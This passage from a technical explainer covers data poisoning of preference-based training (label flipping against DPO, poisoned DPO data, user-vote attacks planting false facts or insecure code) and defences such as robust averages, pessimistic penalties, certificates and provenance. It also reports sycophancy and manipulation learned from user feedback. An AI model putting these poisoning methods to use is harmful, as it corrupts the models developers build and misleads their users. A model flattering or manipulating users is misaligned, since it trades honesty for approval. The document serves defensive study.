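where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy still chooses at random, but a small difference in reward can have a large effect. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000.

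*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The developer can then train the language model itself by minimizing

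$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x)}\right)$$

over the stored comparisons, where $a_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $a_l$ is the other one. An attacker has no reward model to tamper with here, but every false label acts directly on the policy.

### How a flipped label moves the policy

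*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how an attacker can choose which preference labels to flip so that DPO produces a predetermined policy with as few flips as possible. The attacker knows all the data and can flip any label, but can't add comparisons or edit the text.

They study a simple class of policies in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,a)^\top\theta}$. Here $\psi(x,a)$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, which the attacker also knows, and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Write $\Delta\psi_i$ for the features of the preferred response in record $i$ minus those of the other response, and $m_i=\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^\top(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ for the lead that the current policy gives the preferred response. The record's contribution to the gradient of the loss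 is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i\quad\text{before the flip, and}\quad +\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i\quad\text{after it.}$$

Because $\sigma(m_i)+\sigma(-m_i)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by exactly $v_i=\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, whatever the current weights are. The attacker can calculate this before training begins.

Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights of the attacker's target policy, and $g^\dagger$ the gradient of the genuine loss at those weights. Yang and colleagues include a penalty that keeps $\theta$ near the reference weights and ensures that the loss has a single minimum. Training therefore ends at $\theta^\dagger$ if the attacker finds a set $F$ of records with

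$$\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^\dagger$$

If the sum is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the trained weights are within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves.

In an invented example with one feature, each of 100 comparisons is between a response that mentions a certain brand and one that doesn't, and raters prefer the mention in 30 of them. With $\beta=1$, a reference weight of zero and no extra penalty, training gives the feature a weight of $\ln(30/70)\approx-0.85$. The attacker wants $+0.85$. At that weight, the genuine gradient is $70\times0.7-30\times0.3=40$, and flipping one of the 70 labels that disfavor the mention lowers it by 1. The attacker therefore needs 40 flips to bring the gradient to zero, after which 70 of the 100 labels favor the mention.

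With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the attacker would need 400 flips. The gradient is a sum over all records, so the number of flips grows with the amount of genuine data that contradicts the attacker. Yang and colleagues prove that the attacker always needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2/(2\beta)$ flips, or 20 in the example with 100 comparisons. They also cite a 2025 proof by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

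### Finding the labels to flip

With many features, the attacker has to find a small set of records whose vectors add up to a given vector. Finding the smallest such set is infeasible in general for large datasets, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods.

The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack first lets each record count any whole number of times. The possible sums then form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and standard methods can look for a point near the target. To discourage solutions that use a record more than once, the attacker minimizes

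$$\|Vz+g^\dagger\|_2^2+M^2\|z\|_2^2$$

where the columns of $V$ are the vectors $v_i$, the entries of $z$ are whole numbers, and $M$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that if $M$ is large enough and $z$ has no negative entries, the best solution uses each record at most once. They also prove that if $M$ is small enough, the best solution among ordinary flips is the one with the fewest flips.

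These two requirements can conflict. In the test on real preferences, the first proof required $M$ to be at least 6.72 and the second required it to be at most about 1.32, so no value satisfied both. The proofs also assume an exact search. For 50 records, the approximate search is guaranteed only to find a distance within about 240 million times the minimum, although it did far better in practice.

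The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack is simpler. At each step, it selects the record whose vector best aligns with the remaining shift, subtracts that vector, and repeats until the remainder is small or no flips are left. If some set of $K$ flips reaches the target, this method provably finds it when the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. For vectors of equal length and an exact target, the absolute cosine of the angle between any two must be below $1/(2K-1)$, which is about 0.05 for ten flips.

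### What the flipping experiment measured

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They used an unmodified DistilBERT, a small language model, to convert each prompt and response into 768 features. They fitted the weights on 20,000 comparisons and ran the attacks on much smaller subsets. For each attack, they picked some records at random and calculated the combined effect of flipping them. The attack method received only that effect and had to identify the flipped records.

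The lattice attack found all seven flips among 50 records when $M$ was small. The greedy attack had to find ten flips among 401 records and could choose up to 15. It did better on a subset selected for varied vectors than on a random subset. The largest cosine between two vectors was 0.263 in the varied subset and 0.807 in the random one. The attack's guarantee covered at most two flips on the varied subset and one on the random subset, so it did not extend to the attack's success with ten.

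The flips were 14% of the records in one test and 2.5% in the other. These percentages don't show how many labels an attacker would need to flip, because the researchers chose the flips first and derived the target policy from them. They therefore knew that a set of flips could produce the policy, and how many flips it contained. An attacker who starts from a harmful policy may need many more flips, or may find that no set of flips produces it.

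The search was also easier than it would be in a large log. With 768 features, 50 or even 401 vectors are probably linearly independent. The equation $Vx=-g^\dagger$ then has only one solution, which can be found with ordinary linear algebra instead of a lattice or greedy search. This method fails when a log has more records than features, a case the experiments don't cover.

The policy retrained with the recovered flips was about 0.012 from the target policy, while the attacked policy in a separate test was 0.224 from the clean one. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack moves the policy towards its target. But when they used a large $M$ and the lattice attack missed most of the flips, the distance from the target hardly changed. If those flips moved the policy by 0.224, missing most of them should have left it much further from the target. The two tests may have used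 different amounts of training, which would make their distances hard to compare.

These policies only assigned probabilities to stored responses and did not write any text. When a neural network is trained in full, the effect of a flip changes with the weights, and the loss can have many minima. The attacker can still calculate the effect at the target weights, but Yang and colleagues give no guarantee that training will end at those weights.

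### Poisoning models that write text

Two studies from October 2026 tested false preferences in models that generate responses. The attackers supplied whole training examples instead of flipping existing labels.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO training in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. Both models tested learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but this preference carried over only partly to the text they wrote for new prompts.

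The paper suggests that this happens because DPO trains the model on the relative preference between two responses. Training can achieve this by making the rejected response less likely, without making the attacker's response likely enough to appear. A test that only measures which of two responses the model prefers can therefore overstate an attack's effect.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the DPO data for a small model that answers questions about images. On one of three tasks, the model then gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, while its accuracy on unaffected questions was about 86%. The effect lasted through five passes over the data. The attacker's success therefore depends heavily on the task and the poisoned examples, not only on their share of the data.

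### Changing a model with prompts and votes

Ordinary users can choose a prompt and rate what the model produces, but they can't write its responses or change other people's votes. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Hypnosis* that prompting and rating are enough to plant false information in a model that learns from feedback.

In one attack, the attacker prompts the model to choose at random between a harmless statement and a false one. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false statement and can also give a thumbs-down to the harmless one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may become more likely to make the false statement to people who never used the attacker's prompt.

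The random choice matters because a vote can only change a probability that has room to move. Suppose the model produces the false statement with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where training adjusts $z$. An upvote pushes $z$ upwards with a strength of $1-p$, since that is the derivative of $\log p$. The attacker gets a chance to cast this vote in a share $p$ of attempts, so the average push per attempt is

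$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to produce the false statement or not, and only about 0.01 when it almost always or almost never produces it. This simplified calculation is not from the paper but is consistent with its reasoning. Telling the model to repeat the false statement would produce many records with little to learn from.

In bandit terms, the attacker injects records with a context and reward of their choosing and arranges for the logging policy to pick the arm. Because the model wrote each response, checking the log for responses it didn't write would not reveal the attack.

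### How many votes, and how much they changed

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which learns from single votes instead of comparisons. KTO minimizes the average of

$$1-\sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-z_0(x)\right]\right)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $z_0(x)$ is a baseline based on how far the model has moved from the reference. A thumbs-up therefore favours raising the probability of a response, and a thumbs-down favours lowering it.

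The main experiment used 2,000 records, 200 of which were poisoned to teach the model about an invented animal. The researchers then gave the model questions, each with a false and a harmless answer, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the false one. The other experiments planted fake financial news and a preference for code that skips a security check.

| Planted content | Poisoned records | Ordinary records | False answers without poisoning | False answers with poisoning |
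|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the target question added to the prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animal, with responses written by the attacker | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the 51% in the first row means training removed the model's preference for the harmless answer but didn't create a clear preference for the false one. Adding the target question to the prompt worked better because it made the attacker's prompts more like those other users would write. The code experiment needed 2,000 poisoned records, although the paper says a few hundred are enough to change such behaviour.

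Raising the number of ordinary votes from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced the effect of the fake news by only 12 percentage points, because those votes were about unrelated subjects. No genuine voter had rated a statement about the invented animal either, so the attacker supplied all the feedback on that subject, as with an article that a news site has hardly ever shown. In the brand example, the attacker had to flip a fixed share of the log because all the genuine labels concerned the brand.

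The ordinary votes were also unusually easy for the attacker to overcome. They came from UltraFeedback, a dataset Zephyr had already trained on, so the researchers expected them to change the model very little. A company's fresh feedback could change the model in many ways and weaken the attack.

### Limits of the user-vote study

A script built the dataset and assigned the votes, and the researchers trained the model themselves. If the model gave the false statement half the time, a real attacker would need about 400 exchanges to collect 200 upvotes on it, which one person could manage. But a large company may collect millions of votes and train on only some of them, while the largest experiment had 10,000 ordinary votes. The study therefore doesn't show that one person can change a commercial chatbot for all its users.

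The multiple-choice tests also don't measure what users see, because a model may prefer a false answer to a harmless one but rarely write the false one. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* adds tests of DPO and open-ended answers, and reports that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO.

For the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value and trained for three passes instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. The models in the multiple-choice tests were trained at the higher rate, so some of them may not have been able to write normal answers, and a company would probably not release such a model.

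Hilel and colleagues used only one model and a small set of false claims. They treat the result as a warning about a possible weakness and don't claim that anyone has exploited it in a deployed chatbot.

### Biased ratings without an attacker

User feedback has already caused problems in a deployed model without any known attack. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Hilel and colleagues describe the sycophancy as an unexpected result of training on user feedback.

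Honest votes can produce this behaviour if many people like hearing that they are right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* uses simulated users to study how harmful behaviour can emerge this way. In each round, the researchers generated thousands of conversations and had a model judge how satisfied the user would be. They gave the top sixteenth a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on those labels with KTO. Nobody tampered with the ratings, but the chatbot was learning to please the simulated users, whether or not that helped them.

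Bias and poisoning need different checks. A shared liking for flattery appears in votes from many accounts on many subjects, so removing a few suspicious users won't correct it. The votes in Hilel and colleagues' attack would come from very few accounts and concern one subject. Limiting votes per account would make that attack harder but wouldn't reduce sycophancy. Expert ratings of a sample of the most popular answers could reveal both problems, though the sample might miss a rare subject chosen by an attacker.

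### Filtering feedback before training

Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack. They note that most companies disclose little about how they process feedback, so unpublished filters may already block the attack. They don't test any filters.

The attacker's prompt has to supply the false statement, so the response largely repeats the prompt, which should be easy to detect. A developer could exclude votes on such responses from training. This would also remove honest votes on tasks such as proofreading, where a good response repeats most of the prompt, but those tasks are a poor source of facts.

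A general test of the finished model would probably miss the planted information. When the attacker could write the responses directly, Zephyr's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, even though the model accepted the false information in 97% of the questions. A more useful check is to compare the old and new models' answers on subjects that received a sudden burst of votes.

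Flipped comparisons are harder to find because honest raters often disagree. If one response scores 1 point higher than another in the Bradley–Terry model, two honest raters disagree 39% of the time. Flipping 2.5% of the labels at random would raise the disagreement between the log and a new set of honest raters only to about 40%. Comparing the log with a secure backup would reveal any label changed after storage, but not one that a dishonest rater entered. For labels that get past such checks, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes changing DPO to tolerate a limited number of flips.

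## Learning from a log when part of it is false

A site that suspects tampering usually can't tell which records are false, but it may be able to put an upper limit on their number. Suppose it is confident that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its log is false. Then $\varepsilon$ and how often an arm appears in the log determine how wrong that arm's average reward could be.

### How far false records can move an average

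Take an arm with a share $q$ of a log of $N$ records, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can change $\varepsilon N$ rewards, and each change moves the sum of the arm's rewards by at most 1. The arm has $qN$ records, so its mean moves by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon N}{qN}=\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

If an attacker falsifies 1% of the log, and all the false records belong to an arm with 5% of the records, then a fifth of that arm's records are false. In a log of 10,000 records, for example, the attacker changes 100 of the arm's 500 rewards.

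No rule can reliably pick the better of two arms if the attacker can change enough records to erase the gap between them. Suppose the attacker can change up to 100 records. Arm A has 9,500 records and a true mean of 0.5, and arm B has 500 records and a logged mean of 0.5. B's true mean could be 0.7, if the attacker erased 100 clicks, or 0.3, if the attacker added 100. The log is the same either way, so the learner can't tell which is true. Picking A loses 0.2 if B's true mean is 0.7, and picking B loses 0.2 if it is 0.3. When the true gap is larger than 0.2, the better arm keeps the higher logged average whatever the attacker does, apart from sampling error.

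More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the attacker's effect. In a log of a million records, B has 50,000 and the attacker can change 10,000 of them, which is still a fifth. The standard error of B's mean falls from about 0.022 to 0.002, but the attacker can still move the mean by 0.2. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, find the same limit in live algorithms, where false rewards can make similar arms indistinguishable even with infinitely many samples. They measure a problem's difficulty by an *effective gap*, which is the true gap between two arms minus the error the attacker can add to each.

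A larger log does help if the attacker can place only a fixed number of false records. With 100 false rewards among B's 50,000, B's mean reward moves by at most 0.002. Logging B more often also helps. If B made up half of the log instead of 5%, an attacker who controls 1% of all records could move its mean by at most 0.02.

Some papers use $\varepsilon$ to describe a weaker form of corruption. In Altschuler and colleagues' model, each reward has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being false, whichever arm it comes from. With rewards between 0 and 1, this moves an arm's expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$, because the attacker can't concentrate false rewards on an arm that rarely appears in the log. An attacker who reads the finished log before editing it can target such an arm, and this kind of attacker fits the adversarial model in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025).

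The limit gets worse as the number of arms grows. With $K$ arms, at least one has a share of $1/K$ or less, so the attacker can move some arm's mean by $K\varepsilon$, up to the whole range of rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to prove that for a model with $d$ features and $H$ steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $dH\varepsilon$. Their proof uses a problem with many steps, but the argument about the rarest arm needs only one step. If a site shows 20 articles equally often, an attacker who changes 1% of the log can move one article's mean by 0.2. If the site also keeps separate averages for five kinds of reader, there are 100 combinations, and the same attacker could rewrite every reward for one of them.

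### Trimmed means and medians of means

Like the trimmed mean, the *median of means* tolerates some false values. It divides the records at random into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

Suppose we divide the minutes that nine readers spent on an article into three blocks: (4, 2, 5), (3, 6, 4) and (3, 5, 4). The attacker changes the 5 in the last block to 500.

| Estimate | Genuine data | After the change |
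|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 59.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 4.00 | 4.14 |
| Median of means | 4.00 | 4.33 |

The false value raises the average of the last block to 169, but the median does not depend on how high that average is. This works as long as most blocks contain no false values. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) explains that the estimate follows the majority of the blocks, so there should be at least twice as many blocks as false values. More blocks mean fewer records in each, which makes the block averages noisier.

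With either estimator, false values can cause an error that more data doesn't remove. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) proves that if a share $\alpha$ of the values is false, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ for all distributions with finite variance, however large the sample. A version of the trimmed mean achieves this bound. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that the median of means does too. For distributions with few extreme values, the trimmed mean's error is nearly proportional to $\alpha$. The median of means does worse on some lopsided distributions of this kind, with an error of order $\alpha^{2/3}$, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean.

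In a log, $\alpha$ is the share of false values within one arm's records, so it can be as high as $\varepsilon/q$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 20%, although only 1% of the whole log is false. De Juan and Mazuelas cite a guarantee for the trimmed mean that covers shares up to 13%, so the guarantee does not apply to the example.

Clicks pose a more basic problem because a false click is recorded as a 1, just like a genuine one. Lugosi and Mendelson note that trimming protects against extreme values but doesn't rule out other damaging changes. Suppose B has 250 clicks in 500 showings and the attacker changes 100 non-clicks to clicks, raising the mean from 0.5 to 0.7. Trimming 20% from each end removes 100 clicks and 100 non-clicks, leaving 250 clicks in 300 records. The trimmed mean is therefore 0.83, which is further from the true 0.5 than the ordinary mean is.

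In general, if an arm's recorded click rate is $p$ and the learner trims a share $\gamma$ from each end, the result is

$$\frac{p-\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\qquad\text{for }\gamma\le p\le 1-\gamma$$

and it is 0 below this range and 1 above it. The trimmed mean never falls as $p$ rises. If the learner trims the same share from every arm, it can therefore produce ties but can't put two arms back in their true order after an attack has reversed them. On a news site with click rates around 3%, trimming 5% from each end would discard every click.

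The median of means fails differently, by giving the same estimate for very different click rates. To tolerate 100 false rewards among B's 500, it needs more than 200 blocks, so each can hold only two records. The average of a block is then 0, 0.5 or 1, and in a large sample the median is 0.5 for any click rate between about 30% and 70%. This hides the effect of the attack on B, but it would also hide a real difference between click rates of 35% and 65%.

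Robust averages are therefore more useful for revenue or viewing time than for clicks. Even for these, an attacker who expects a robust average will log a false viewing time of six minutes instead of 500, so that it doesn't stand out as an outlier.

### Adding a corruption term to pessimism

The usual pessimistic penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_a}$, because random errors partly cancel as the number of records $N_a$ grows. False rewards that all shift the average in the same direction don't cancel. If the log grows and the share of false records stays the same, the penalty shrinks towards zero but the possible error stays at $\varepsilon/q$, so the learner treats the average as more reliable even though it can be just as wrong.

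The learner can allow for this by adding the largest error that the attacker could have caused:

$$\hat\mu_a-b_a-\frac{\varepsilon N}{N_a}$$

Here $b_a$ is the ordinary penalty. The added term equals $\varepsilon/q$ for an arm with share $q$.

In the table, A has a genuine mean of 0.60 over 9,500 showings. B's true mean is 0.50, but the attacker has raised its logged mean to 0.70 with 100 false clicks. The ordinary penalty uses the same formula as before, with two arms and a 5% probability of error.

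| Arm | Recorded mean | Ordinary penalty | Corruption term | Lower bound without the term | Lower bound with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.634 | 0.434 |

Ordinary pessimism picks B and loses 0.1. With the extra term, the learner picks A.

If the attacker changes only rewards, the earlier proof for pessimism still holds with the larger penalty. The loss is at most $2(b_{a^*}+\varepsilon/q_{a^*})$, where $a^*$ is the best arm and $q_{a^*}$ is its share of the log. A greedy learner with unlimited data could lose up to $\varepsilon/q$, where $q$ is the rarest arm's share, and this loss is 0.2 here. When the best arm has 95% of the records, the corruption part of the pessimism bound is only 0.021. Pessimism therefore has the same advantage under corruption as it does on clean data.

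Because of the corruption term, the learner picks A and loses 0.1 even if nobody tampered with the log and B's true mean is 0.70. It would pick B only if B's recorded mean were above 0.84. An arm with less than 1% of the log gets a corruption term above 1, so the learner will not pick it even if every recorded visitor clicked.

Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no learner that doesn't know whether the log is clean can avoid a loss of this kind. Suppose the log shows a mean of 0.6 for B and 0.5 for A. If the log is clean, B is better, so a learner whose loss vanishes on every large clean log must choose B. But the log would look the same if B's true mean were 0.4 and an attacker had added 100 false clicks, and then choosing B loses 0.1. This is half the earlier figure of 0.2 because one of the two histories has no attacker in it. If B's share of the log were as small as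 $\varepsilon$, the loss would be 0.5.

The site therefore has to get $\varepsilon$ from a source other than the logged rewards. An upper limit on $\varepsilon$ is enough, as *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) notes for a model in which every arm has the same share of false rewards. A high limit makes the learner reject more good arms, but one that is too low removes the protection. If the attacker changes 200 of B's rewards when the site has allowed for 100, B's recorded mean is 0.90, its lower bound is 0.634, and the learner chooses B again.

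### Guarantees for models with features

Most sites fit a model to features instead of keeping a separate average for every arm and kind of reader. Zhang and colleagues study a linear model under a strong attacker, who reads the finished log and replaces any $\varepsilon N$ records with anything, including different contexts and arms. The learner uses a regression method that tolerates a share of false records. Their theory covers multi-step problems, of which a bandit is the one-step case.

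When the log covers every direction of the features, the learner needs no penalty. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage by $\xi$, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. In a bandit without contexts, $\xi$ is the rarest arm's share of the log. The loss is then of order $\varepsilon/\xi$, plus a term that vanishes as the log grows. Up to constants, this matches the limit for separate averages. The learner doesn't need $\varepsilon$ as an input unless its regression method does.

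When coverage is partial, Zhang and colleagues add a pessimistic penalty that depends on $\varepsilon$. The learner can then compete with any policy that the log covers, but the loss is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For an arm with share $q$, the corruption part of the penalty is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/q}$, ignoring constants and the number of features. In the example this is 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 that the attacker can cause.

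Zhang and colleagues accept the looser penalty because the tighter one, proportional to $\varepsilon$, works poorly in linear models with poor coverage. In a simulation with three features and a million records, 1% of them false, the tighter penalty was close to the worst possible error when coverage was good. As one direction became rare, the tighter penalty grew rapidly, while the possible error and the looser penalty stayed limited. They conclude that neither penalty is tight everywhere.

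*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) improves on the square root and also covers nonlinear models. It measures corruption by its total size. In the one-step case, the reward in record $i$ is the true expected reward plus noise plus a corruption $\zeta_i$, and the learner knows $\zeta=\sum_i|\zeta_i|$. The attacker in this paper alters each reward as the site collects it, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker edits the finished log and can choose which records to change after seeing their outcomes.

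The method fits the model by weighted least squares, dividing the squared error of each record by

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\frac{u_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $u_i$ is large for a record unlike the rest of the log, and $\alpha$ is a setting that falls as $\zeta$ rises. An unusual record can pull the model a long way, as the single young reader did in the small news log, so the method gives it less weight. Since $u_i$ itself depends on the weights, the algorithm computes both repeatedly until the weights settle.

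Without contexts, every record of an arm gets the same weight, so weighting leaves the arm's average unchanged. The weights still matter because the algorithm also uses them to calculate its pessimistic penalty. For a rarely logged arm, the formulas give a penalty proportional to $\zeta/N_a$. If the attacker changes $\varepsilon N$ rewards by 1 each, the penalty is again proportional to $\varepsilon/q$. The simple corruption term and the weighted regression therefore agree where both apply.

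Ye and colleagues prove that corruption of size $\zeta$ adds a loss of order $\zeta/(nC)$, where $n$ is the number of records in the log and $C$ measures its coverage. In a simple bandit, $C$ is the rarest arm's share of the records. They also prove a matching lower bound for linear models. Another version of their result requires the log to cover only the best policy. If $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks at the same rate as on clean data.

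A practical version of the weighted method measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten neural networks. In tests on three simulated robots, with random and planned changes to the rewards and to the recorded movements, it scored 2,213 on average, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. On Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 7,300 with random changes to the rewards but only 1,017 with planned ones. The unweighted method scored 243 under the planned changes, so weighting roughly quadrupled the score but didn't remove the damage.

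In these tests, Ye and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ instead of calculating it from a known $\zeta$. A researcher with a simulator can run each candidate setting and measure its true performance, but a site operator with only a log would have to compare the settings using the same false rewards.

### Corrupted preferences

In feedback for language models, the same response rarely appears twice, so a single false label can reverse all the log's evidence about a response. Any guarantee must come from features that many responses share, so it depends on how well those features describe what people prefer.

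*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the problem to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, so developers can build on methods for that setting. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents that affect one another. The data are comparisons of recorded sequences with one preference label per agent, and an adversary can corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way.

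A good outcome here is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. If the clean data cover every relevant policy, Nika and colleagues can learn policies whose distance from equilibrium is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the data cover only the equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it, the distance is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues found the same loss of precision under partial coverage.

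Both of Nika and colleagues' methods would take too long to compute. Their paper also gives a faster algorithm with a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ guarantee for a weaker kind of equilibrium. These results are proofs about models with suitable coverage, and they don't test how a language model behaves after training on false votes.

### Certifying a choice

Another kind of guarantee, a *certificate*, applies to a site's particular log. It gives a number of false records too small to have changed the learner's choice, rather than a limit on the loss. Ye and colleagues mention COPA, a method in which Wu and co-authors propose two certification criteria for offline reinforcement learning and combine what is learned from different parts of the data.

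Combining policies by a simple vote can produce a certificate. The learner divides the log into groups, with each record's place fixed in advance, learns a policy from each group separately, and lets the policies vote on which arm to show. A changed record affects only one group and therefore only one vote. Switching that vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so if the winner leads by $v$ votes and the attacker changed fewer than $v/2$ records, the learner would have chosen the same arm from the clean log.

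Certifying a choice against 100 false records requires the winner to lead by more than 200 votes, so there must be more than 200 groups. Splitting a log of 10,000 records among them leaves each group with fewer than 50 records, only two or three of which concern B. Policies learned from so little data will often be wrong about B, and they may vote for A only because the log covers A well. The certificate guarantees that the attacker did not change the choice, but the choice may still be poor.

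Voting also gives no protection against an altered reward model, which can change the scores in every group at once.

### Verifying rewards and recording their origin

A site can also check the data before launch rather than wait for side effects in live traffic. A small sample can reveal false rewards if the site chooses the right records to check. Suppose 100 of B's 500 rewards are false and the rest of the log is clean. A random sample of 20 from all 10,000 records would miss every false reward 82% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random sample of 20 from B's records. The site should therefore check the arm it is about to adopt and any close rival whose rewards the attacker might have lowered.

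A site can use verified records to correct an average as well as to detect an attack. If it checks 100 of B's records at random and finds 20 false clicks, the average error is 0.2. Subtracting this from the recorded mean of 0.70 gives 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.04. If the check finds no errors, the site keeps the recorded mean.

A site can set the limit $\varepsilon$ used in pessimism by checking a random sample of the whole log. If 300 records drawn at random are all genuine, the site can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the log is false. A rare arm is still not safe, because falsifying 1% of the log was enough to change a fifth of B's rewards.

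Checking a sample of logged rewards assumes that the site has a reliable second source for each one, such as payment records that the attacker can't edit, and that the attacker can't predict which records the site will check. Some feedback has no second source. A sales record can show that a reviewer bought a product, but not that the five-star rating was sincere. A click from a program posing as a reader would pass the check because the click really happened. Checking only rewards also misses false propensities and changed contexts.

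*Provenance* is a record of where data came from, such as which account gave a rating, when, and which system stored it. If the system adds a digital signature when it writes each record, anyone who later edits the reward must also forge the signature. This would stop the night-time attack on the news log unless the intruder had the signing key. The signatures also need to cover the order of the records to catch deletions and insertions.

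A signature proves that a record hasn't changed since it was stored, but not that it was true. Paid reviewers and dishonest raters submit feedback through the normal system, so it receives valid signatures. The site can still use provenance to limit how much each of them contributes. If it accepts one rating per account for each film, the attacker who promoted *Glitter* in the million-round example would need about 90,000 accounts. That limit protects the site only if accounts are hard to create or steal.

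### Trusted samples and fresh random choices

A site can keep a *trusted sample*, a small set of records that it has verified and stored where the attacker can't change them. This sample can be more useful than a much larger log that may contain false records. With 500 records of B, up to 100 of them false, the ordinary penalty and the corruption term add up to 0.266. A trusted sample of 31 records has no corruption term, and its ordinary penalty is less than 0.266.

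The site could use the trusted sample to estimate B's average directly or to test whether the main log's average is plausible. It could also use the sample to set $V_a$, the limit in Cheung and Lyu's algorithm on the difference between an arm's logged and live averages. The sample needs enough records of the arm. If it has the same mix of arms as the old policy's log, 1,000 trusted records contain only about 50 of B, and perhaps none from the kind of reader that an attacker has targeted.

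A trusted sample also has to represent current visitors, because otherwise a change in their taste could look like an attack. It is safer to score the trusted images independently, because if the same altered reward model scores both them and the main log, comparing the two may not reveal the alteration.

A site can address poor coverage by collecting new randomised data. Zhang and colleagues point out that trying two arms uniformly at random greatly increases the share of the rare one, which reduces the error from order $\varepsilon/q$ to order $\varepsilon$. If the site shows A and B equally often and the attacker can still change 1% of the new rewards, the possible shift is 0.02 instead of 0.2. With 400 new visitors for each arm and true means of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035. The site would usually find that A is better, even if the attacker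 causes the full shift of 0.02.

The test is less reliable at ordinary click rates. If A has a click rate of 4% and B has 3%, a shift of 0.02 is twice the true gap, so false records in 1% of the new data could still reverse the result. The site then has to keep the corrupted share below about 0.5% and collect several thousand visits per arm. An attacker who controls enough fake visitors can distort this test too, because randomising the choice of article doesn't make the clicks genuine.

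A test on the general public can also miss an attack on a small group. Nine false clicks were enough to steer what one type of reader would see, and that type made up only 106 of 163,667 visits in the Yahoo test data. A new experiment with 800 visitors would include about 0.5 such readers on average. To check what those readers would see, the site would have to recruit them specifically or run the test for much longer.

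A news site may accept losing a few clicks to a random trial, but a hospital can't assign treatments at random just because it distrusts its records. It may have to rely on verified past cases and rule out rarely used treatments until it has better evidence.
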